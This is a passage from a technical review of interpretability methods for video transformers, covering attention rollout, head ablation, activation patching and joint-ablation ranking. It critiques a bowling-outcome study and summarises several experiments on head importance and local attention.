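Rollout's disadvantage is much larger in the last two rows. This may be because it produces the same map for every label, which matters more when a picture contains evidence for two labels. The breast MRI comparison is consistent with this explanation, since Grad-CAM and gradient-weighted rollout did better when they took the class into account.

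A map can be stable without being faithful. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) found that rollout maps from an image transformer hardly changed when the input changed slightly, but they were nearly flat, and their correlation with the effect of removing parts of the image was practically zero (−0.023). *Sparks of Explainability* describes a more basic check, randomizing the network's weights layer by layer. Some methods still produce coherent, plausible maps when the whole network is random, so those maps can't depend on anything the network learned.

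*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) reports a result in rollout's favour. On 594 images, a small vision transformer with rollout had less than half the deletion area of two families of convolutional networks, and its class probability was close to chance after 40% of the pixels had been removed. But the comparison changes both the network and the explanation method, and a network that handles missing pixels poorly will have a steep deletion curve with almost any pixel ranking.

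Several alternatives to attention are available for video. *REVEX* (2024) adapts six methods that remove parts of the input, including LIME, SHAP and RISE, which averages over many random masks. Integrated Gradients instead adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one. Koot and Lu (2021) used it in *VideoLightFormer* to compare a video transformer with TSM, a convolutional network. Importance peaked at three separate moments for the transformer and at one for TSM. Koot and Lu considered the transformer's three top frames a more interpretable summary of the video. They judged plausibility from example videos and did not hide the frames to test whether the predictions depended on them.

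Trędowicz and colleagues designed one of the more thorough sets of tests for video. They test whole frames, regions within frames and both together on Something-Something v2, Kinetics-400 and COIN (videos of everyday procedures), with random and central maps as controls. Their model, VideoMamba, has no attention weights and instead processes tokens in sequence while updating an internal state, so the results don't apply to attention maps. The same tests would work for ViViT, however.

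In *Emoception*, Xia, Khan and colleagues (2026) present a method designed for ViViT. They trained the network to recognise from 32 frames of a video game whether the player's arousal was rising, falling or steady. To explain its predictions, they multiplied attention by the gradient for the chosen class, using a variant of Chefer and colleagues' relevance method that needs less computation.

Their shortcut averages the attention and the gradients over the heads before multiplying them, which can erase evidence that only some heads provide. In the earlier two-head example for the label "closer", multiplying within each head gave the late frames a value of 0.20. Averaging first gives them a weight of 0.55 and a gradient of −0.25, so the product is negative and the late frames disappear from the map. An analyst can hide those frames to test which map is right about them.

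## Testing heads and layers by changing the network

Masking parts of the input shows which moments a prediction depends on, but not which heads carry the information. To test a head, an analyst has to leave the clip unchanged and change the head's output.

### Replacing a head's output

Head ablation overwrites one head's output, which in ViViT-B is 64 numbers per token, and leaves the layer's other heads unchanged. The simplest replacement is zero. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) considers the head's average output over a dataset slightly better, because zero has no special meaning inside the network. Activation patching uses the values the same head produced on another clip.

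One function can do all three with the ViViT code used earlier:

```python
def replace_head(attention, h, value):
    def hook(module, args, output):
        out = output[0].clone()
        out[..., 64*h : 64*(h+1)] = value
        return (out,) + output[1:]
    return attention.register_forward_hook(hook)
```

`attention` is one of the `VivitSelfAttention` modules, and `h` counts heads from 0. The value is 0 for zero ablation, a list of 64 averages for mean ablation, or the numbers saved from another clip for patching. Calling `.remove()` on the result undoes the change. The head's attention map stays the same because the function doesn't change its weights, but the maps of all later layers can change.

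These replacements also differ in strength. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts them on one scale, using pairs of inputs that require opposite answers. The scale assigns 1 to a component's value on the actual input, −1 to its value on the opposite input, and 0 to the midpoint. The experiments used language models that judge statements true or false, but the arithmetic applies to any network.

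Suppose one number in a head's output is 6 when two objects approach each other, 2 when the same clip runs backwards, and 5 on average over the dataset.

| Replacement | New value | Position on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 1 |
| Dataset mean | 5 | 0.5 |
| Midpoint of the pair | 4 | 0 |
| Value from the reversed clip | 2 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 |

Mean ablation leaves half of the signal about direction. Zero ablation also fails to erase the signal, and it pushes the measured value well past that of the reversed clip. Two studies that ablate the same head in different ways can therefore disagree about how much it matters.

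### Why one missing head often goes unnoticed

Ablating one head often changes very little. Similarly, removing single attention outputs from the Minecraft agent VPT rarely mattered unless the agent was already uncertain. One reason is that other parts of the network can compensate. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), removing an attention layer from a language model led a later attention layer to contribute substantially more to the answer. The model was trained without dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training, so it hadn't learned to compensate that way.

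According to Heimersheim and Nanda, this kind of compensation replaced about 70% of the lost contribution. If a head adds 2.0 to the logit for "bowling" and later layers replace 1.4 of it, ablation lowers the logit by only 0.6. The head then seems less than a third as important as it was in the intact network.

Ahmad and colleagues dispute that the compensating parts become active only after the damage. In Gemma 2, one neuron lowered the model's margin for the correct verdict by 2.1 while the network was intact. As the researchers weakened and then inverted the main signal, this effect shrank almost linearly and then reversed, until the neuron raised the margin by as much as 3.9.

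Of 81 such components in four models, 68 responded reliably to the main signal, and 52 of these worked against it. That proportion may not be typical, because Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose weights were related to words for truth and falsity. Whichever explanation is right, ablating a single head can underestimate its normal contribution.

Simple duplication has the same effect, as it does in a masking test when two slices both show the release. If either of two heads is enough for the model to predict the label, the test has to include removing both at once.

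### Activation patching

Patching can be more specific than ablation because it replaces a head's output with realistic values from another clip that the analyst chooses. The analyst runs the model on the first clip and saves the head's output, then runs the model on a second clip and replaces the head's output with the saved one. If the prediction moves towards that of the first clip, the head's output contains information that distinguishes the two clips and affects the prediction.

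*Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026), which applies patching to models that combine images and text, measures the effect with the logit difference. For a clip of two objects approaching each other and its reversed version, this would be

LD = logit("closer") − logit("away").

A common way to turn it into a recovery score is

recovery = (LD_patched − LD_reversed)/(LD_original − LD_reversed).

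Suppose LD is 4 on the original clip and −4 on the reversed one. If copying a head's output from the original run into the reversed run raises LD to −1, the recovery is 3/8, or 37.5%. The score depends only on the two competing labels, so a change that affects neither counts as zero.

The direction of copying matters. Copying from the original run into the reversed one tests whether a part is enough to restore the original label. Copying the other way tests whether the original label needs that part. Heimersheim and Nanda show why the answers can differ, using two components that both feed into a third. Applied to two heads, their example looks like this:

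| The label requires | One head's original output in the reversed run | One head's reversed output in the original run |
|---|---|---|
| both heads | no effect | label weakens |
| either head | label recovers | no effect |

The choice of clips determines what patching can find. Patching between two separately filmed throws can't show whether a component carries information about the outcome or about some other difference, such as the lane. A clip and its reversed version contain the same frames and differ only in their order. The edited copies from the earlier test replace the release with more run-up, so they differ from the originals only at that point.

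A video token at a given position covers different moments in the original and reversed clips, so copying its values from one to the other transfers picture content as well as information about order. Copying only the classification token's part of a head's output avoids this mismatch, but tests only what the head adds to that token.

Patched values also contain information added by earlier layers. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows this with image transformers that count objects. Copying the token of an additional object into a one-object image changed the count from 1 to 2, but only in early layers. In the middle layers, copying the token of an object that was in both images also changed the count. When the token came from the one-object image, the count went from 2 to 1. By then, that token evidently contained information about the rest of the picture, as the ball's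 token may in the middle layers of ViViT.

### The bowling study

Chereddy used attention maps, ablation and patching to argue that ViViT represents whether a bowling throw succeeds, even though it labels both a strike and a gutter ball "bowling". Chereddy concludes that attention gathers the evidence about the outcome and the MLPs combine it.

The argument starts with head 8 in layer 9, which attended to the ball hitting the pins, and head 8 in layer 10, which produced the overlays that seem to follow the ball to the pins (layers are numbered 0 to 11). Chereddy calls such heads "outcome-detectors" but acknowledges that the maps provide no numerical evidence.

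The location given for the first head, "patches 60-80", is also ambiguous because Chereddy doesn't state how the patches are numbered.

| Numbering rule | Place | Time |
|---|---|---|
| starts again in each slice | rows 4 and 5 | any slice |
| runs through the clip, column changing fastest | rows 4 and 5 | first slice only |
| runs through the clip, slice changing fastest | mostly row 0, column 4 | every slice |

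Hugging Face's code uses the second rule for its token sequence. If the study's numbers also follow that rule, the attention falls on the first two sampled frames, well before the impact the head is supposed to detect. The first rule fits the description better, but readers can't confirm from the numbers that the study used it.

#### From the probe to the length of a difference

Chereddy next trained linear probes to distinguish the classification token of the strike run from that of the gutter run. The probes were 100% accurate from layer 0 onwards. Chereddy rightly calls this result misleading and attributes it to superficial differences between the videos. But a linear probe can always separate two different vectors, so 100% accuracy is guaranteed when there is only one vector from each video.

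The study then subtracted the gutter activations from the strike activations in each layer and measured the length of the difference. This length grew from about 75 at layer 5 to over 250 at layer 11. Chereddy calls this an increase of over 300%, but it is roughly 230%, because the final length is about 3.3 times the first. Chereddy concludes that the network amplifies a signal for success or failure.

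The length of the difference reflects everything that distinguishes the two videos, not only the outcome, and it would also grow if the activations became larger with depth. Measuring the difference between two videos of strikes would provide a baseline. If that difference grew just as much, the growth would have nothing to do with the outcome.

#### Removing 313 tokens

To test whether the label depends on the visible action, Chereddy zeroed 313 of the 3,136 video tokens (10%). These were the tokens that contributed most to the "bowling" logit, not those that received the most attention, so the test doesn't directly evaluate the attention maps.

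| Video | "Bowling" before | "Bowling" after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | 16.9954 | 16.6583 | −0.34 |
| Gutter ball | 16.5200 | 16.5044 | −0.02 |

Even after the ablation, "bowling" in the strike video was 7.5 logits ahead of "throwing ball", or odds of about 1,850 to 1, so the label doesn't depend on these tokens alone. Chereddy didn't compare the result with ablating 313 random tokens, and doesn't say at which layer the tokens were set to zero. The layer matters because a token's information may already have spread to other tokens by a later layer.

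Chereddy interprets the small change as strong evidence that a hidden outcome circuit works independently of classification. But the experiment measured the "bowling" logit, not the difference between success and failure. A simpler explanation, that most of the remaining 2,823 tokens still show a bowling alley, fits the result equally well. Kinetics has no separate labels for strikes and gutter balls, so the classifier can classify a clip correctly without telling them apart.

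#### What the recovery percentages measure

For the patching test, Chereddy copied the output of one attention block or one MLP at a time from the strike run into the gutter run. Each attention block contains all 12 heads of a layer. The recovery score compares the resulting change at layer 11 with the original difference between the two runs.

| Layer | Attention | MLP | MLP minus attention |
|---|---|---|---|
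| 4 | 54.41% | 60.17% | 5.76 |
| 5 | 50.22% | 57.49% | 7.27 |
| 6 | 43.62% | 49.11% | 5.49 |
| 7 | 40.38% | 42.55% | 2.17 |
| 8 | 37.72% | 42.10% | 4.38 |
| 9 | 44.43% | 58.66% | 14.23 |
| 10 | 47.61% | 43.39% | −4.22 |

Chereddy concludes that attention contributes partially while MLPs are the primary drivers. The claim covers layers 4 to 9, where the MLP recovers more than attention at every layer, but often by only a few points. At layer 10, which contains the head shown in the overlays, attention recovers more.

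The larger problem is the formula,

recovery = ‖Δ_patch‖/‖Δ_strike‖ × sign(Δ_patch · Δ_strike) × 100,

where Δ_strike is the original difference between the runs, Δ_patch is the change caused by patching, and the double bars indicate a vector's length. The formula compares lengths and uses direction only to choose a plus or minus sign. A large change that has almost nothing to do with the original difference can therefore receive a high score.

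For example, let Δ_strike be (10, 0) and Δ_patch be (0.5, 4.97). The second vector is half as long as the first, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.1. Chereddy's formula gives 50%. Projecting the change onto the original difference,

(Δ_patch · Δ_strike)/‖Δ_strike‖² × 100,

gives 5%, because only 0.5 of the required 10 points in the right direction. All 14 published scores are positive, so every patch moved the activations at least slightly towards the strike run. But a score of 50% could mean that patching restored half of the difference or almost none of it.

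Even a corrected formula wouldn't establish the proposed division of labour. An MLP's output in the strike run already reflects the attention in that layer and all earlier layers, so copying it copies the results of both gathering and composing. The 14 scores also add up to 672%, so they can't be separate shares of one total.

The study's main limitation, which Chereddy acknowledges, is that it uses one pair of videos and one model, so the supposed circuit may depend on details such as background texture. Chereddy still regards the result as an existence proof of "hidden cognition". That goes too far if the background could explain the difference, since any two different videos will produce different activations. The attention and patching results are a reasonable starting point for a larger study, but they don't show that head 8 detects outcomes, because none of the reported interventions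 changed that head alone.

A stronger test would use many strikes and gutter balls from different lanes, train the probe on some and test it on others, and score patching by projection. Patching one strike into another would show how much of the effect comes from ordinary differences between videos.

### Ranking heads by removing many at once

Kowal, Dave and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*, tried to find out what individual heads represent before testing their importance. They grouped each head's keys into regions that extend through space and time, then clustered similar regions across 30 videos into what they called concepts. In VideoMAE, the most important concept for "Dropping something into something" covered the object until someone dropped it, and then the object together with its container.

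This is closer to a sequence of phases than to a heat map that stays on the ball. However, the published examples come from only two videos per concept, and similar-looking hands and containers could produce the same regions without any sensitivity to order.

The ranking method matters more for testing heads. Because masking a single concept had little effect, Kowal and colleagues masked large random sets of concepts across all layers and heads, usually 4,000 times. For each concept, they then averaged the results from every set that included it.

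Masking concepts jointly produced a better ranking than masking them one at a time. The comparison used randomly cropped regions in VideoMAE and removed concepts in order of importance, starting with either the most or the least important. Switching from single to joint masking lowered the score for removing the most important concepts first from 0.240 to 0.157, where lower is better. It raised the score for removing the least important first from 0.300 to 0.607, where higher is better.

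They also ranked whole heads for six Something-Something classes that involve spilling. Removing the least important third raised accuracy on those classes from 37.1% to 41.4% and reduced computation by a third. With half the heads removed, accuracy was still 37.8%. The ranking was specific to spills, so the removed heads may still help VideoMAE distinguish the other 168 classes.

#### Pruning in driver monitoring

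Panadero Palenzuela, Schörkhuber and Gelautz (2025), in *Importance-Guided Interpretability and Pruning for Video Transformers in Driver Action Recognition*, used importance scores to select attention maps and to make networks smaller. They ranked heads by setting each head's attention to zero in turn, but pruned whole layers, so the accuracy figures don't test the ranking of individual heads.

Removing a head or layer changes the correct label's probability and the distribution over all labels, and the score for that head or layer is the average of these two changes. *Vision Transformer Interpretability for Video-based Action Recognition* (Panadero Palenzuela, 2025) gives the full results for a dataset of driver actions and for UCF101, a general action dataset.

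| Model and layers removed | Driver actions | UCF101 |
|---|---|---|
| Video Swin, none | 88.97% | 91.22% |
| Video Swin, six least relevant | 88.04% | 86.07% |
| Video Swin, six most relevant | 3.26% | 4.62% |
| TimeSformer, none | 85.87% | 91.01% |
| TimeSformer, least relevant | 90.08% | 87.31% |
| TimeSformer, most relevant | 9.78% | 6.85% |

Removing six of Video Swin's 24 layers lowered its score by less than one point on driver actions but by about five points on UCF101. The first layer was the most relevant in both models. Removing it disrupts everything that follows, because every later layer was trained on its output, so its high relevance doesn't show that the network recognises actions there.

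The attention maps of highly ranked heads often covered useful details, such as a phone or a bottle, while those of low-ranked heads fell on the steering wheel or the background. Across the last two layers of Video Swin, just seven heads were the most relevant for all 20 driver actions. In a supplement, Panadero Palenzuela and colleagues report that one of these seven attended to the driver's head whatever the action and had high relevance on all test videos, so a head can be highly relevant without following the phases of an action.

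### What 3,000 joint ablations found

Yang and colleagues ran a much larger test on their four video transformers, each with 384 heads, measuring accuracy on four tasks. The action task used ten Something-Something classes, and the object task used nine UCF101 classes of people playing instruments. The direction task distinguished leftward from rightward movement. The outcome task distinguished completed actions from failed or pretended ones, with 500 videos of each kind, so it tested success and failure far more broadly than a comparison of one strike with one gutter ball.

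In each of 3,000 trials on the action task, they replaced the outputs of a random quarter of the heads with their averages. They then trained a new linear probe on the encoder's output and recorded how much accuracy fell. A head's importance was its average loss over all the trials that included it:

I(h) = (1/N_h) Σ D(S), summed over the trials whose set S contains h,

where N_h is the number of those trials, about 750, and D(S) is the loss of accuracy. Each trial removes 96 heads, so the score also includes losses due to the other 95. It is useful for comparing heads but is not the cost of removing one head alone.

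The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after removing the most or least important quarter according to the action ranking.

| Model | Quarter removed | Action | Object | Direction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | most important | −34.3 | −30.6 | −31.1 | −19.3 |
| V-JEPA | least important | +3.9 | +0.8 | +1.8 | +2.5 |
| VideoMAE | most important | −25.7 | −51.6 | −10.0 | −11.8 |
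| VideoMAE | least important | +6.1 | −5.2 | +2.5 | +2.1 |
| V-JEPA 2 | most important | −27.9 | −26.6 | −20.7 | −16.1 |
| V-JEPA 2 | least important | +12.9 | 0.0 | +3.2 | +2.5 |
| VideoMAE V2 | most important | −23.9 | −11.1 | −8.9 | −6.1 |
| VideoMAE V2 | least important | +8.6 | 0.0 | +8.9 | +3.2 |

Heads that matter for actions also tend to matter for objects, direction and outcome. In V-JEPA, the quarter of heads most important for actions and the quarter most important for objects had 57 heads in common, compared with 24 expected by chance. Many important heads therefore seem to provide general visual information rather than a specific link between two phases. The pattern is weaker in VideoMAE V2, where the overlap was only 34 heads.

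The gains from removing unimportant heads are uncertain, partly because the action test had 280 videos, which gives each accuracy figure a standard error of up to three points. Yang and colleagues also appear to have ranked the heads and measured the gains on actions using the same test videos, which would make those gains larger than they would be on new videos.

A head's attention map is only a weak guide to its importance. Heads with shorter spatial attention distances tended to matter more in all four models. But importance rankings predicted from seven properties, including attention distance and the size of the change after ablation, correlated with the actual rankings at only 0.28 in V-JEPA and about 0.36 to 0.42 in the other three.

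Part of the explanation is that a head's importance depends on what the MLPs do with its output. When Yang and colleagues disabled the MLP in one of V-JEPA's layers, the ranking of the heads in that layer changed substantially. They also kept only the less important half of the heads, then recovered some of the lost accuracy by retraining only the MLPs, without action labels. These results are better evidence than the bowling study that attention and MLPs work together, but they don't suggest a clean division between gathering and composing.

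### Local attention and fixed patterns

In V-JEPA, removing the quarter of heads with the shortest spatial attention distances caused the largest loss, 43.6 points on actions, compared with 34.3 for the quarter with the highest importance scores. Individual importance scores had underestimated the effect of removing this set. Removing spatially local heads was also more damaging than removing the highest-scoring ones in V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE V2, and about equally damaging in VideoMAE.

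Short-range attention can still connect distant places because its effects accumulate over layers. Yang and colleagues kept either the more local or the less local half of V-JEPA's heads, slightly changed a token at the centre of the picture and measured the response at the picture's edges. The response was stronger with the less local heads in early layers, but with the more local heads in later layers.

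The same can happen across time. If four successive layers each have a head that reaches back two slices, information can pass from slice 5 to slice 13. A model could therefore connect the release to the impact even if no frame-to-frame matrix has a bright cell linking them, so the lack of one is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the connection.

#### Replacing attention with a fixed kernel

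Yang and colleagues then tested whether local heads need to adapt their attention to the video. For each head, they averaged the attention weights over many videos and over all pairs of tokens with the same offset in space and time. This gave a fixed kernel, a set of weights that depends only on relative position. For instance, a kernel might always give 40% of the weight to the token itself and 15% to each of its four neighbours, whatever the clip shows. The values the head collects still come from the current video.

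| V-JEPA heads replaced | Loss with average outputs | Share of the loss restored by fixed kernels |
|---|---|---|
| most important quarter | 34.3 points | 27% |
| most spatially local quarter | 43.6 points | 56% |
| most temporally local quarter | not stated as a number | 75% |

Replacing the spatially local heads with fixed kernels lowers performance by about 19 points instead of 43.6. Much of their useful work is therefore routinely gathering information from nearby tokens, and their attention maps could look almost the same for every clip. The permutation control would classify many of these heads as following position. This is a good reason not to interpret their maps as evidence of an action sequence, but it doesn't mean the heads are unimportant.

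Conversely, a head with a striking long-range map may matter less than the map suggests. It may still be useful, since removing the long-range heads first did more damage than removing the lowest-ranked ones first. The fixed kernels restored only 27% of the loss for the most important quarter of heads, so attention that adapts to the video, or at least to position in the frame, probably matters in those heads. These findings come from linear probes on limited sets of classes, and a supervised network such as ViViT could behave differently.

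#### Blocking nearby attention

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) changed the attention weights themselves. They first trained probes on V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE V2 to distinguish possible from impossible events, such as an object vanishing. In all sizes of V-JEPA 2 and the largest VideoMAE V2, the probes' accuracy rose sharply about a third of the way through the network. Probes that detected shuffled videos improved at a similar depth. In V-JEPA 2, unusually local heads also appeared alongside long-range ones at this depth.

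In those layers, Joseph and colleagues zeroed the attention to nearby tokens and scaled up the remaining weights to add up to 1. They used 16-frame clips, which V-JEPA 2 turned into 8 slices of 196 tokens each. The table shows how well probes could then read the direction of a moving ball, recognise impossible events and classify still images. The direction score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

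| Attention blocked | Direction, R² | Possible or impossible | Still images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Within 1 patch | 0.96 | 71.4% | 33.8% |
| Within 7 patches | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Within 1 slice | 0.94 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Within 3 slices | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Within 3 patches and 1 slice combined | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

Joseph and colleagues conclude that motion and physics depend on local attention at this depth. The effect on still images is small, so general damage probably doesn't explain most of the losses. But some of the restrictions are not very local. In an eight-slice clip, blocking everything within three slices removes 69% of the slices on average. Joseph and colleagues don't compare this with blocking equally many distant tokens.

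The narrowest restriction is better evidence. Blocking attention within one patch removes at most five of 196 positions in each slice, yet accuracy on impossible events falls by almost seven points. The results for direction also show that testing one restriction at a time can miss an effect. Blocking either nearby places or nearby times hardly affects direction, but blocking both almost eliminates it, apparently because the model can use either route when the other is unavailable.

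An analyst can apply these methods to a ViViT-style head that passed the earlier test for links between phases. With its attention replaced by a fixed kernel, the head still gathers information from other frames in its usual pattern, but that pattern no longer responds to the particular throw. If the logit difference between two order-dependent labels stays the same, the model doesn't depend on that response from this head. The analyst should then replace the attention in all the heads with similar links together, because the others may still respond to the throw. As a control, the analyst can do the same to an equal number of heads without such links in the same layers.
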